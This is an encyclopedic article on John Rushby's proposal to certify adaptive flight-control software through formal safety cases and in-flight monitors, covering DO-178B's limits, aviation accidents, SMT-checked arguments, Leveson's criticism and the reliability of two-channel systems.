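# John Rushby's Safety-Case Approach to Certifying Adaptive Systems

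## Why adaptive flight control did not fit the certification rules

John Rushby's safety-case approach is a proposal for approving flight-control software that changes its own behaviour in flight. When he proposed it, Rushby was a program director at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. His field is formal methods, which use mathematical logic to prove that software or hardware has a given property.

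Rushby defines certification as the judgement that the risks of using a particular system in a particular setting are acceptable. For software on civil aircraft in the 2000s, that judgement rested mainly on DO-178B, a 1992 guidance document from the American standards body RTCA. NASA had already flown adaptive controllers. *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control Project Full Scale Flight Validation* (Bosworth, 2009) lists one on a NASA F-15 in 1999 and others in 2006 and 2008. No adaptive controller had reached civil aviation, partly because nobody knew how to approve one.

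The proposal took shape over four papers. In *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007), Rushby called the existing approach hugely expensive and a barrier to innovation, and suggested that part of the approval could happen while the system runs. In January 2008 he began a three-year project on adaptive systems within Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control (IRAC), a NASA research effort on keeping aircraft flyable after faults, damage or loss of control. *Runtime Certification* (2008), written for a workshop in Budapest that spring with funding from NASA and the National Science Foundation, set out the argument. *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* (2008) presented it to aerospace engineers in Honolulu in August. *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, which followed in April 2009, again with NASA funding, added a worked example that a computer could check.

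NASA funded this work because it hoped adaptive control would make severe damage to aircraft more survivable. *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control* (2007), NASA's technical plan for the project, identifies at least eight transport accidents between 1977 and 2005 that followed significant damage to the airframe or control surfaces, killing 1,114 people in total. It also acknowledges that self-modifying software does not fit the validation processes required for flight certification.

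### How a controller adapts

A conventional flight controller moves the control surfaces to bring the error to zero, where the error is the difference between the state the pilot or autopilot sets and the state the sensors measure. It bases these movements on the error and its recent history. Engineers design the controller against a mathematical model of the aircraft and prove that the design has certain properties relative to that model, such as that the error shrinks smoothly and without overshoot. No real aircraft matches its model exactly, because dents, dirt and weight distribution all change its behaviour, so the engineers also show that the controller tolerates some mismatch.

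One set of controller settings, or gains, is rarely enough, because an aircraft handles differently when it is low, slow and heavy than when it is high, fast and light. Designers therefore prepare many sets and blend between them as conditions change. Rushby writes in his undated slides *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that there can be as many as 30 of these gain schedules, and that each has to pass certification.

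An adaptive controller has a second mechanism that alters what the first one does. Some only tune a few parameters within a fixed model, while others learn with no model at all. The slides describe a design called model reference adaptive control, which sits between those extremes. A reference model takes the pilot's command and calculates how a well-behaved aircraft would respond, say with a pitch rate x_m. Sensors measure the actual pitch rate x. The difference, x_e = x_m − x, goes to a conventional controller that reacts both to the present error and to the error accumulated so far. A neural network supplies a correction of its own, u_ad. The pitch acceleration that the system asks for is then

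ẋ_d = ẋ_m + K_P x_e + K_I ∫ x_e dt − u_ad

where K_P and K_I are fixed gains and the dot means rate of change. In a last step, dynamic inversion, the software runs a model of the aircraft backwards to find the surface deflections that should produce this acceleration.

If that model is right, the network has almost nothing to correct. If part of the tail is gone, the aircraft delivers less acceleration than the model predicts, the error persists, and the network adapts its internal weights until u_ad makes up the shortfall. In an "indirect" variant, a statistical estimator instead revises the model inside the inversion step.

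Rushby worries that the two components sharing the control task in this arrangement could interfere with each other. If the elevator loses half its effect, the conventional part and the network each build up a correction for the same lasting error. Together they may supply more than the missing half, so the nose overshoots, the error changes sign and both corrections start to unwind. If the two components react at badly matched speeds, the swings can grow.

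One way to rule this out is to prove two statements that support each other: the conventional part keeps the aircraft stable as long as the adaptation stays small, and the adaptation stays small as long as the conventional part works correctly. Rushby thought advanced control theory could provide such a proof, and noted that Ashish Tiwari had already verified some properties of the indirect variant by machine.

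Engineers want adaptive flight control to handle damaged aircraft and unexpected attitudes (such as upside down), to trim each aircraft more efficiently, and to reduce the number of gain schedules. Rushby took the first two motives less seriously than NASA did. Proponents often cite a DC-10 that lost all its hydraulics at Sioux City and a Boeing 737 whose rudder jammed hard over near Pittsburgh, but in both cases Rushby preferred to solve the problem with a better airplane. For unusual attitudes, he would rather add an outer layer of software programmed with aerobatic manoeuvres than change the primary controls. He also saw no useful way to specify in advance what damage a controller should handle. For example, a piece of a flight surface may come off cleanly, or it may stay on and flap.

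### The X-15 crash

Rushby begins his list of certification difficulties with the loss of an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, and its pilot, which he attributes to adaptive control. NASA and the US Air Force had three X-15s. The pilot selected the control gains on two of them, while a system called the MH-96 adjusted the gains automatically on the third as the pressure of the airflow changed. The third aircraft broke up on 15 November 1967, killing Major Michael Adams.

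NASA's later reviews describe a longer chain of causes. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, place its start one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, when the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Nobody had tested the motor for that altitude. Adams had no reliable control while the disturbance lasted, drifted off heading and went into a spin. He came out of it into an inverted dive. At that point the MH-96 failed by entering a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that engineers already knew it was prone to near maximum gain. The oscillation drove the control surfaces back and forth to the end of their travel at 26 degrees per second. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up.

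Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to the loads from those oscillations. They think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had disengaged the adaptive system when he switched to manual control, as he should have, and that ground control would very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. Rushby is therefore right about the final cause but leaves out the earlier ones. NASA (2015) says, more mildly, that the control system "contributed", whereas Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report in which the cause is a "non-robust adaptive controller".

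The crash is weak evidence against adaptive control in general. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident in which a crew member died on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. By 2015, NASA's baseline design for the Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, included an adaptive component. The designers had kept it simple and tied it to classical stability margins. It matters more for certification that, by NASA's account, engineers had considered the limit cycle benign because they had judged it only within its own subsystem.

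### What DO-178B asks for

Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none occurs in the life of a whole fleet. Rushby derives the usual target from a fleet of a hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, the rate for each condition must be no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby estimates that nobody can measure or predict software failure rates much below 10⁻³, so the standard relies instead on evidence about how the developers did their work.

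Under DO-178B, developers first specify everything the software must do, in high-level and then low-level requirements. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement. Engineers also derive their tests from the requirements. For Level A, the most critical software, the tests must meet a coverage criterion called MC/DC, which requires showing that each condition in each decision in the code can change that decision's outcome on its own. The certifier reviews all of this for one final configuration, which will not change in service.

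An adaptive controller runs into trouble at the first step because its requirements are deliberately incomplete, leaving it to learn some of its behaviour in flight. The learning rule is an ordinary program, so developers can write requirements for it and check its code, which is worth doing. But these checks don't establish what the controller will do with the elevator ten minutes after the tail has been damaged, which the certifier needs to know.

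The network's weights also break traceability. The code traces to a requirement, but the weights, which determine the code's output, trace to what happened on that particular flight.

Adaptive flight control is hard to test because a test needs an expected result. The same stick movement at the same speed and height can produce different control-surface deflections, depending on the network's earlier inputs, so a pass on the ground applies only to the weights at the time of the test. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) doesn't help much, because a neural network is nearly all arithmetic and has few decisions to cover. A small set of tests can meet the criterion without exercising the learned behaviour. Soon after the weights begin to change, the system also no longer matches the configuration that the certifier examined as final.

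Rushby sums up the last difficulties by saying that the software is not a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm. This is a little imprecise, because many adaptive controllers will produce the same output every time if given the same complete history. However, DO-178B's reviews and tests depend on a fixed relation between the present input and the present output, which these controllers lack. Rushby concluded in the Honolulu slides that it is not productive to treat a neural network as just another way of implementing software and then try to apply DO-178B to it.

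RTCA published a successor, DO-178C, in December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognised it in *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013) as an acceptable means of compliance, "but not the only means". The guidance still consists of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European counterpart of the FAA circular. Regulators have since begun separate work on machine learning.

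### Correct software and safe software

Rushby attributed these failures to a choice about where safety analysis stops. Aircraft makers analyse safety directly by listing hazards, working out which combinations of faults could cause each one, and tracing the effects of each component's failure. This analysis extends down to the top-level software requirements. Below that level, developers instead have to show that the code matches its requirements exactly, on the theory that an exact match cannot introduce hazards the analysts have not already considered.

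Software is correct if it does what its requirements specify, and safe if it does not lead to harm. Correct software can still be unsafe. Rushby gives the example of a jet engine's thrust reverser, whose doors the engine can blow off if it delivers more than idle thrust while they are unlatched. To prevent this, the reverser's controller must send a signal to the engine's controller. If the people writing the requirements overlook that signal, both controllers can be correct and the engine can still blow off the doors. A controller that responds slightly more slowly than specified, on the other hand, is incorrect but may be harmless.

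For ordinary software, correctness is a reasonable proxy for safety if the requirements are good. An adaptive controller has no full specification to check it against, so correctness can't serve as that proxy, but its hazards can still be analysed. Rushby therefore wanted safety analysis to extend into the software design, with the developer showing that the implementation adds no new hazards. He expected this to be simpler and more useful than proving that the software exactly matches a specification. The claim that it is simpler is doubtful for a primary flight control, because instability is one of the hazards to exclude, and excluding it requires the same control theory that made the adaptive controller hard to verify.

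### Delayed binding

Rushby treats adaptive systems as the extreme case of a trend he calls "delayed binding", in which a system's configuration becomes final later and later. Traditional certification assumes that a company writes the flight software for one aircraft type and completes it well before the aircraft enters service. By 2008 that was less and less true. Suppliers reused components or bought them off the shelf, separate firms built modules that somebody else assembled, and some systems configured themselves on loading or reconfigured themselves after a fault.

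Rushby reported in 2007 that the data used to configure an airliner's shared computers could run to 50,000 lines, and a mistake in that data can disrupt many functions at once. A given aircraft may use a particular configuration only once, at installation, which leaves little chance to test it. He argued that if software takes its final form only when it is loaded or in flight, some of the checking should move to that stage too.

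Standards have trouble following such changes because committees base them on what the industry has learned from earlier systems, which works well only when the next system resembles the last. The revision from DO-178B to DO-178C took 19 years. DO-254, the companion standard for electronic hardware, was 25 years old when Chris Sidor of the pilots' union ALPA said in a webinar reported by RTCA (2024) that "the system is under stress".

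Two in-flight incidents, on an Airbus A340 and a Boeing 777, also led Rushby to ask how gross errors could get past such rigorous standards. He suggested that certification might owe part of its success to things the standards don't cover, such as a strong safety culture and a reluctance to change designs that work, and that outsourcing and rapid innovation were weakening these.

Rushby cites one finding that fits the suspicion. Researchers ran static analysis, an automatic search for defects in program code, on Level A and Level B avionics software. They found significant numbers of anomalies and no discernible difference in rate between the two levels, although Level A demands more thorough testing. Rushby offers an innocent explanation, that some suppliers may develop both levels in the same way and only test Level A more. The finding is stronger evidence against the value of the extra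 testing than for the role of culture, for which he offers no direct evidence.

Rushby acknowledged that the standards set a minimum level of quality, since they give even mediocre developers firm guidance. DO-178B is so effective at making code meet its low-level requirements that he saw little point in checking them again in flight. He also credited traditional methods with making accidents rare in the conditions that designers anticipate. He proposed adding to these methods, and applicants could already propose an alternative to DO-178B under the existing rules.

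Rushby objected that the standards specify the evidence a developer must produce but leave implicit both the claim it supports and the reasoning that connects them. For example, the purpose of MC/DC coverage may be to show that the testing was thorough, that the requirements were detailed enough, or that the code contains no unintended functions. Experienced people can certify familiar systems without knowing which purpose it serves, but they would need to know for an adaptive controller, because someone must decide what could replace evidence that the developer cannot supply.

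## What a safety case contains and how its argument can be checked

In a safety case, the developer writes down what DO-178B leaves implicit. Rushby divides the case into claims, evidence and argument. In the claims, the developer specifies the harms to be considered and how much risk is acceptable. The evidence consists of the results of analyses, reviews and tests, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence establishes the claims. For the thrust reverser, the developer might claim that the engine never delivers more than idle thrust while the doors are unlatched. Tests of both controllers and of the signal between them would be evidence. In the argument, the developer would have to explain, among other things, why no other fault can bring the engine above idle. Engineers call it an "assurance case" when they apply the same scheme to security or other properties.

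The practice began in Britain. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates cases with an explicit argument to the 1970s, and engineers began to divide the argument into separate claims in the 1990s. Industrial disasters drove much of this. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. Peter Wilkinson, who later worked for the British offshore regulator, recalls in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, wanted both fixed rules and safety cases because rules alone were not enough. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) describes how the regulator went about turning Cullen's recommendations into law.

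Under a safety-case regime, the operator writes the case and the regulator challenges it. The certifying authority evaluates the case or delegates the evaluation to independent assessors. The parties negotiate the case's exact form, usually within a set outline. Rushby noted that by 2009 British authorities used safety cases for air traffic software and military equipment.

### Safety cases in aircraft approval

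Rushby thought safety cases would fit existing aircraft practice fairly well. An applicant already proposes a "means of compliance" to the regulator, along with a plan for the software. Aircraft makers' existing hazard analysis resembles the upper part of a safety case, which Rushby would extend down into the software.

For an adaptive component, the case would examine the hazards it introduces rather than the "correctness" of a neural network. Suppose one hazard is that the network moves the rudder so far that the fin breaks. The developer could place a limiter between the network and the rudder, claim that the rudder never passes a given angle, and prove this for every set of weights the network might learn, without needing to know which weights are right. In his 2009 slides, Rushby recommends this kind of proof for any controller that adapts full-time, so that learning affects performance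 but not safety.

### Arguments as theorems

Rushby acknowledges that a large safety argument can look plausible and still be wrong. Certifiers have no established way to tell whether a long free-form argument is good. John Knight of the University of Virginia had found flaws in several example safety cases. Diagram notations such as the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, make it easier to see which claims depend on which, but they don't test whether the conclusion follows.

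Some advocates of safety cases doubt that formal logic is the right test, because certification always involves judgement about things that are partly unknown. They look instead to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) how people justify conclusions in practice. In his scheme, grounds support a claim through a warrant, a rule connecting the two, which may need its own backing. A qualifier such as "probably" shows how strong the claim is, and a rebuttal describes circumstances that would cast doubt on it. The York researchers first tried to apply this scheme directly to industrial safety cases, according to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, an account prepared for a British assessment of university research. They developed GSN after finding that industrial users needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail.

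Rushby agrees that certification is in the end a human judgement, but thinks Toulmin's case against formal logic works better for ethics or aesthetics. Two people can disagree about a painting with all the facts in front of them. Doubts about an aircraft are mostly doubts about facts, so the developer can write each one down as an assumption instead of weakening the conclusion with "presumably", a word that no theorem prover can handle. Parts of the argument then take the form

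A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

which means that the claim C follows from the design S together with the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. If a necessary assumption is missing, the proof fails and the developer has to work out what else must be true. Once the proof succeeds, experts can concentrate on the assumptions. They ask what evidence supports each one, what could make it false, and what would happen then. Software can also watch some of the assumptions in flight.

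This moves the doubt into the assumptions without reducing it. A proof that rests on twenty independent assumptions, each 99% certain, gives only about 82% confidence in its conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby later adopted this way of multiplying confidences, and suggested that 15 to 25 "high" confidences might combine into a "medium" one. The benefit is that each doubt is now explicit, so somebody can investigate it.

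### The tools

Interactive theorem provers could already check theorems of this form, but an expert has to guide them. The automatic checkers in engineers' design tools need much more detail than a safety analysis normally contains. Rushby therefore proposed using satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers.

An SMT solver takes a set of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. Given x + y = 10, x > 7 and y > 1, it can return x = 8 and y = 2. If the last constraint becomes y > 4, there is no solution. Solvers also handle "uninterpreted" functions, which are specified only as giving equal outputs for equal inputs. An engineer can therefore leave a controller's control laws unspecified, and whatever the solver then proves is true for every possible set of control laws.

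Two techniques extend this to a machine that runs in cycles. In bounded model checking, the tool writes out the first k cycles as a set of constraints and adds the constraint that the desired property fails in at least one of them. A solution is a counterexample, a step-by-step run in which the property fails. If there is no solution, the property holds for the first k cycles but might fail later.

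Induction can rule out later failures. Ordinary induction shows that the property holds at the start, and that whenever it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next. Some true properties fail the second step because a single cycle gives too little information about what came before. In k-induction, the tool checks the first k cycles directly and tries to prove that whenever the property has held for k cycles in a row, it also holds in the next.

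### The self-checking pair

Rushby's worked example is loosely based on the Airbus A340's fuel computers. Two controllers each compute the output, and a checker compares the results. The checker sends the first controller's output to the actuators. If the two outputs ever differ, it raises a fault flag that stays on permanently.

In the model, each controller reads sensor data in one cycle and produces its output in the next. A healthy controller applies the control laws, represented by an uninterpreted function, while a faulty one can output anything except the correct value. Rushby also gives each controller an error signal that is on whenever the controller is faulty. Real hardware has no such signal, so he uses it only to state the properties to prove.

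The first property is that the fault flag is set whenever either controller is in error. The tool finds a one-cycle counterexample in which both controllers fail and produce the same wrong value. When Rushby restricts the property to runs where exactly one controller is in error, the proof succeeds. The design therefore needs an assumption that two faulty controllers never produce the same value. Rushby adds this assumption as an observer, a small component that marks any run that violates it. The property then has to hold only in unmarked runs.

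A failed proof can also expose a badly stated property. Rushby tried to prove the converse, that a raised fault flag means a controller is in error. The proof failed because the flag stays up after a temporary error ends. Rushby reworded the property to cover only the moment the flag goes up, and the tool proved it.

So far, both controllers in the model have received the same sensor data without any mechanism to distribute it. A real aircraft needs such a mechanism, and one computer can read a weak voltage as a 1 while the other reads it as a 0. Rushby adds a distributor that sometimes delivers arbitrary values, and the first property fails again. It fails when the controllers receive different data and one of them makes an error, but its wrong output happens to match what the other has correctly computed from its own data. Rushby adds a second assumption to exclude this case.

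The property that matters most is that, as long as the fault flag is down, the actuators receive what a perfect controller would have sent. This fails too, because the distributor can give both controllers the same wrong data. With a third assumption the proof succeeds. The complete list is:

1. When both controllers are faulty, their outputs differ.
2. When the controllers receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
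3. When both receive the same input, it is the correct input.

A reader can easily check by hand that these assumptions are enough. If the fault flag is down, the outputs agree. The inputs were therefore the same, by the second assumption, and correct, by the third. The first assumption rules out both controllers being faulty. If only one were faulty, its output would differ from the other's, since both started from the same data. So neither is faulty, and the output is correct.

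The developer can also use each assumption to decide what to do next. For the first, the developer must study common causes, such as a shared power supply, and estimate how often independent faults would coincide. For the second, the developer can have the checker compare inputs as well as outputs. For the third, the developer must analyze how the distributor can fail.

### Are the assumptions necessary and sufficient?

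Rushby calls the three assumptions "necessary and sufficient". They are sufficient, by the reasoning above, and necessary in the sense that removing any one of them produces a counterexample. But the system can still work correctly when an assumption is false, so they aren't necessary in the usual, stronger sense. For example, the distributor might send one controller the correct reading of 100 kg of fuel in a tank and send the other 101 kg. If the control laws open the same valve either way, the actuators still get the right command, even though the run violates the second assumption. Rushby mentions that control laws can behave like this and adds the assumption anyway. The third assumption likewise excludes runs in which both controllers receive the same slightly wrong reading and the error makes no difference. A weaker set of assumptions could therefore support the same claim.

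The model as printed excludes even more runs than the wording suggests. A controller's output depends on the previous cycle's data, but the observer for the second assumption compares the outputs with the current cycle's data. When the distributor first sends different data to two healthy controllers, their outputs still agree because both used the earlier, identical data. The observer therefore marks the run, and the proof ignores it. One cycle later, the outputs would normally have differed and the checker would have correctly raised the fault flag.

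Moving the comparison back by one cycle corrects this, and the main result still holds. But the reworded converse, which Rushby had proved again with the distributor in place, no longer does, because different data can make two healthy controllers disagree, which raises the flag even though neither is in error. The tool's inferences were valid, but the formula did not match the English sentence it was meant to express. Under Rushby's division of labour, a person has to catch that mismatch.

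The main limitation for Rushby's purpose is that nothing in the example adapts, and he left an explicitly adaptive system to future work. The controllers in the model have no memory, whereas an adaptive controller's learned weights are a form of memory. Two adaptive controllers that once received different data could learn different weights and keep disagreeing, with no fault in either. The model also defines the right output as whatever the control laws produce. That is reasonable when the concern is broken hardware, but with adaptive control the certifier mainly worries about whether the laws themselves have become unsafe.

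Rushby later described a narrower role for such proofs. On his page at SRI International, he writes that formal verification shows that one formal model is consistent with another, and he counts this as one piece of evidence in a case. Other parts of the case must show that the models match the real system and its intended use, and that the tools are sound.

### Assumptions drawn from accidents

A solver can expose a missing assumption only about something already in the model. Accident reports are another place to look for missing assumptions. Holloway and Johnson studied five American airline accidents in *How Past Loss of Control Accidents May Inform Safety Cases* (2008) and proposed three principles for any safety case for advanced flight control.

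Holloway and Johnson first want evidence that the control system has accurate and timely information about the state of the aircraft. Air Midwest Flight 5481 crashed just after take-off in 2003, killing all 21 people on board. The pilots did not know that incorrect rigging had cut the elevator's nose-down travel to about half, or that the centre of gravity was well behind the permitted limit. Holloway and Johnson think that a sufficiently advanced controller might have prevented the crash, but only if it had correct information about the elevator travel and centre of gravity. Rushby's third assumption is a similar requirement on a much smaller scale.

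The case should also show that pilots have enough information to understand what the control system can do. On American Airlines Flight 587 in 2001, the first officer reversed the rudder pedals several times in less than seven seconds after the plane flew into another aircraft's wake. The resulting loads were about twice the certified limit, and the fin broke off. Investigators found that many pilots misunderstood how well the aircraft's structure was protected against such inputs. The accident also suggests that the limiter in the earlier example would need to account for repeated reversals as well as the rudder's angle.

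Finally, the developer should argue that the system will perform at least as safely as a good pilot. Holloway and Johnson cite the DC-10 at Sioux City, where the crew steered with engine thrust alone and more than 60% of those on board survived. They also cite the Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh, whose pilots could not have been expected to work out how to recover from the rudder reversal, though later studies produced a recovery procedure. The standard of a "good pilot" therefore rises as training improves, and a case that meets it one year might not meet it ten years later.

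Holloway and Johnson don't consider five accidents conclusive, and none of the aircraft had the kind of control system they write about. They don't specify how an assessor would decide whether a system satisfies the principles.

### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, objects to basing approval on an argument for safety at all. She advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were recommending safety cases. In a 2014 mailing-list thread headed *NYTimes*, she says she then read everything she could find on them and wrote a paper against adopting a safety-case regime in the United States. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses "safety case" only to mean an argument that a system is safe.

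Leveson's first objection is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. In her slides *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe", and that people who set out to prove a system safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is. She adds that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work, and that most of those she has seen in the literature are incorrect.

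Leveson's main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. In the official review, quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. Leveson summarizes the investigation as blaming the accident primarily on the use of safety cases, but in the quoted passages Haddon-Cave condemns only this particular safety case and asks that safety cases be about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

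Wilkinson, who helped develop the British offshore regime and so has a stake in it, concedes that there have been few rigorous studies. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from everything else that changed. He points out that fixed rules have the same problem. He also disputes Leveson's unsourced statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. The best evidence he offers in favour is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. But the review dealt with perceived benefits, which are weak evidence about accidents.

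Wilkinson relies on a strong regulator to challenge the safety case and so guard against confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, but they accept that the criticism about confirmation bias is credible.

Leveson would rather have analysts look for ways a system could cause harm. She reports that her hazard analysis method found so many ways an American missile-defence system could launch accidentally that deployment and testing were delayed for six months. In many of those scenarios, every component was working as intended. This is good evidence for searching for hazards directly, though it doesn't show that a safety case would have missed the same scenarios.

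Bloomfield and Rushby try to build the search for flaws into the case itself. They agree with Leveson's 2011 paper that confirmation bias is a natural concern, since developers are building a case in favour of their own system. Outside reviewers help, but they tend to arrive late and only occasionally. Developers should therefore look throughout for "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might fail, and record how they dealt with each one. A separate team might write a "countercase" arguing that the main claim is false. Each step of reasoning should be deductive wherever possible, so that a gap shows up as a missing premise.

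They also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they recommend, where e is the evidence and c the claim, is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

A test result that has a 90% chance of appearing when the system is safe and a 10% chance when it is unsafe scores 0.8. If the chance is 90% in both cases, the score is zero, even if the result looks impressive. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually advise calculating the numbers, but they think it is worth asking how much more likely each item of evidence is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe.

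These are sensible defences against confirmation bias, especially the countercase, which gives somebody a reason to find fault. The automated search in the 2009 example also helps because it covers every run of the model, regardless of what the analyst hopes to find. Leveson's complaint about the lack of evidence is harder to answer. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in training engineers and in research projects with regulators and industry, but were still planning to evaluate the method in industrial use.

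## Monitoring the aircraft in flight and deciding when to switch control

Some assumptions in a safety case concern conditions that nobody can check before take-off, so Rushby proposed in Honolulu checking some of them during the flight. A monitor, a simple program running alongside the controller, would check stated properties and raise an alarm when one failed.

Monitoring was an old idea, and runtime verification researchers already had tools that generate a monitor automatically from a formal statement of the property. Rushby thought his proposal was new in where it got the properties. He proposed monitoring the safety properties of whole systems, the assumptions in the safety case, and any departure from the behaviour that engineers saw in testing. He chose these over the more obvious source, the software's own requirements, because code developed under DO-178B rarely violates its requirements,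 and code that meets them can still be unsafe, as in the thrust reverser example.

### What to monitor

In February 2005 an Airbus A340 (G-VATL) was flying from Hong Kong to London when one engine ran down in Dutch airspace. A few minutes later a second engine began to lose power. The aircraft had plenty of fuel, but it was in the wrong tanks. The AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) traces the problem to the two computers that control fuel transfer. The outputs of the computer in charge had failed, but it did not hand over to the other, possibly because the other had an even lower health rating. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer disregarded its signal because at least one fuel computer still seemed to be working. The crew landed at Amsterdam on three engines.

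Rushby points out that checking the fuel computers against their low-level requirements would not have caught this, because faulty requirements were the root of the problem. He would monitor the fuel system as a whole. A monitor can only detect that something bad has happened, so it can't detect a violation of "the pumps will eventually move fuel", because the pumps might still start later. If the requirement is instead that the pumps run at least once an hour, a monitor can detect when they haven't. It could also check whether the distribution of fuel among the tanks is acceptable.

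Assumptions are convenient to monitor because the theorems in the safety case already list them, but some concern conditions that are hard to sense. Rushby gives the example of a Boeing 777, registered 9M-MRG, that took off from Perth in August 2005. On autopilot, it pitched up and climbed from about 38,000 to 41,000 feet while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots. Rushby writes that the unit measuring the aircraft's motion had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart software was written on the assumption that there would be at most one. He thought a monitor could not have checked this assumption directly, because a system cannot always detect which of its parts are faulty.

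The official investigation makes this a weaker example than Rushby suggests. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth* (2007), one accelerometer had failed in 2001, and the unit had recorded the failure and stopped using that sensor. Another failed about a second before the upset, and a software error then let the unit use the first one again, with its false high readings. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* (Johnson and Holloway, 2007) calls the first one a "known faulty accelerometer". A monitor could therefore have checked that the unit never went back to a sensor it had excluded, if somebody had thought of that property beforehand.

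On the same flight, the primary flight computer also ran a simple check, comparing the unit's accelerations with those from an independent backup. The ATSB found that this made the initial pitching less severe.

To detect problems that nobody has thought of, Rushby borrows a method from computer security, where tools can detect a virus because an infected program behaves differently. During testing, engineers record the paths that the program takes and the relations that always hold between its variables. In flight, the monitor raises an alarm if the program departs from this record. Engineers could not get a suitable record by analysing the code, because a mistake in the code would look like normal behaviour.

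An alarm of this kind may only mean that the tests missed a harmless case, so Rushby suggests that logging the alarm is often better than acting on it. The method also suits a conventional controller better than an adaptive one, which is supposed to depart from its tested behaviour as it learns.

### Switching to adaptive control

In the 2009 design, a conventional controller flies the aircraft unless a monitor finds that the assumptions behind its safety case no longer hold. The monitor then switches the aircraft to adaptive control. Rushby hoped this would support a strong argument that the switch happens only when no conventional choice is left. He expected a certifier to be fairly lenient about the adaptive controller, since an aircraft that needs it may be doomed anyway, but to have "extreme concern" about whatever activates it.

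This concern is reasonable because every aircraft would carry the switch on every flight, but very few would ever suffer the damage it is designed for. If the monitor misses damage, the aircraft stays under conventional control, as it would have without the new system, whereas a false alarm puts a healthy aircraft under the control of software that nobody has certified for normal flight.

A broken assumption is also an imperfect sign that conventional control has failed because, as Rushby acknowledges, the assumption may not matter in the situation at hand. In the self-checking pair, for example, two slightly different sensor readings violate an assumption even if the actuators still receive the right command. Assumptions only need to be strong enough to prove safety, but if they also trigger a mode switch, they must be weak enough to hold whenever conventional control can still cope, which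 is much harder to achieve.

A mistaken automatic response can be dangerous, as it was on American Airlines Flight 903. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of this Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls while the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. The roll rate was real, but the monitoring software classified it as implausible and reset a data bus as if the bus were faulty. This temporarily blanked the pilots' electronic flight instruments.

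### The mathematics of a possibly perfect monitor

Rushby worked with Bev Littlewood, a statistician at City University London, on how much a monitor can improve a system's reliability. Littlewood had met a similar problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. One contains about 100,000 lines of code, and its developers had to show only that it would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

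*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses a different measure for each kind of system. A reliability of 0.999 means that a system fails about once in 1,000 demands. A probability of perfection of 0.999 means that if engineers built 1,000 systems in a similar way, about one of them would ever fail. "Perfect" here means that the system never violates its critical safety properties.

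The probability that two complex systems fail together equals the product of their individual failure probabilities only if their failures are independent. Experiments by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, among others, showed that engineers cannot assume independence even when separate teams write the programs. Failures can coincide because some situations are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each system fails on a random 10% of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each system then fails once in 1,000 demands, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million. Instead, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all demands, which is a hundred times more often.

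Multiplication does work if one of the systems is possibly perfect. Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Together they can fail only if A fails on the present demand and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every demand. For given values of the two probabilities, it therefore tells an assessor nothing about whether A will fail on this one. So

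P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

where p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect. If both are 0.001, the combined system fails at most once in a million demands, which is a reliability of at least 0.999999.

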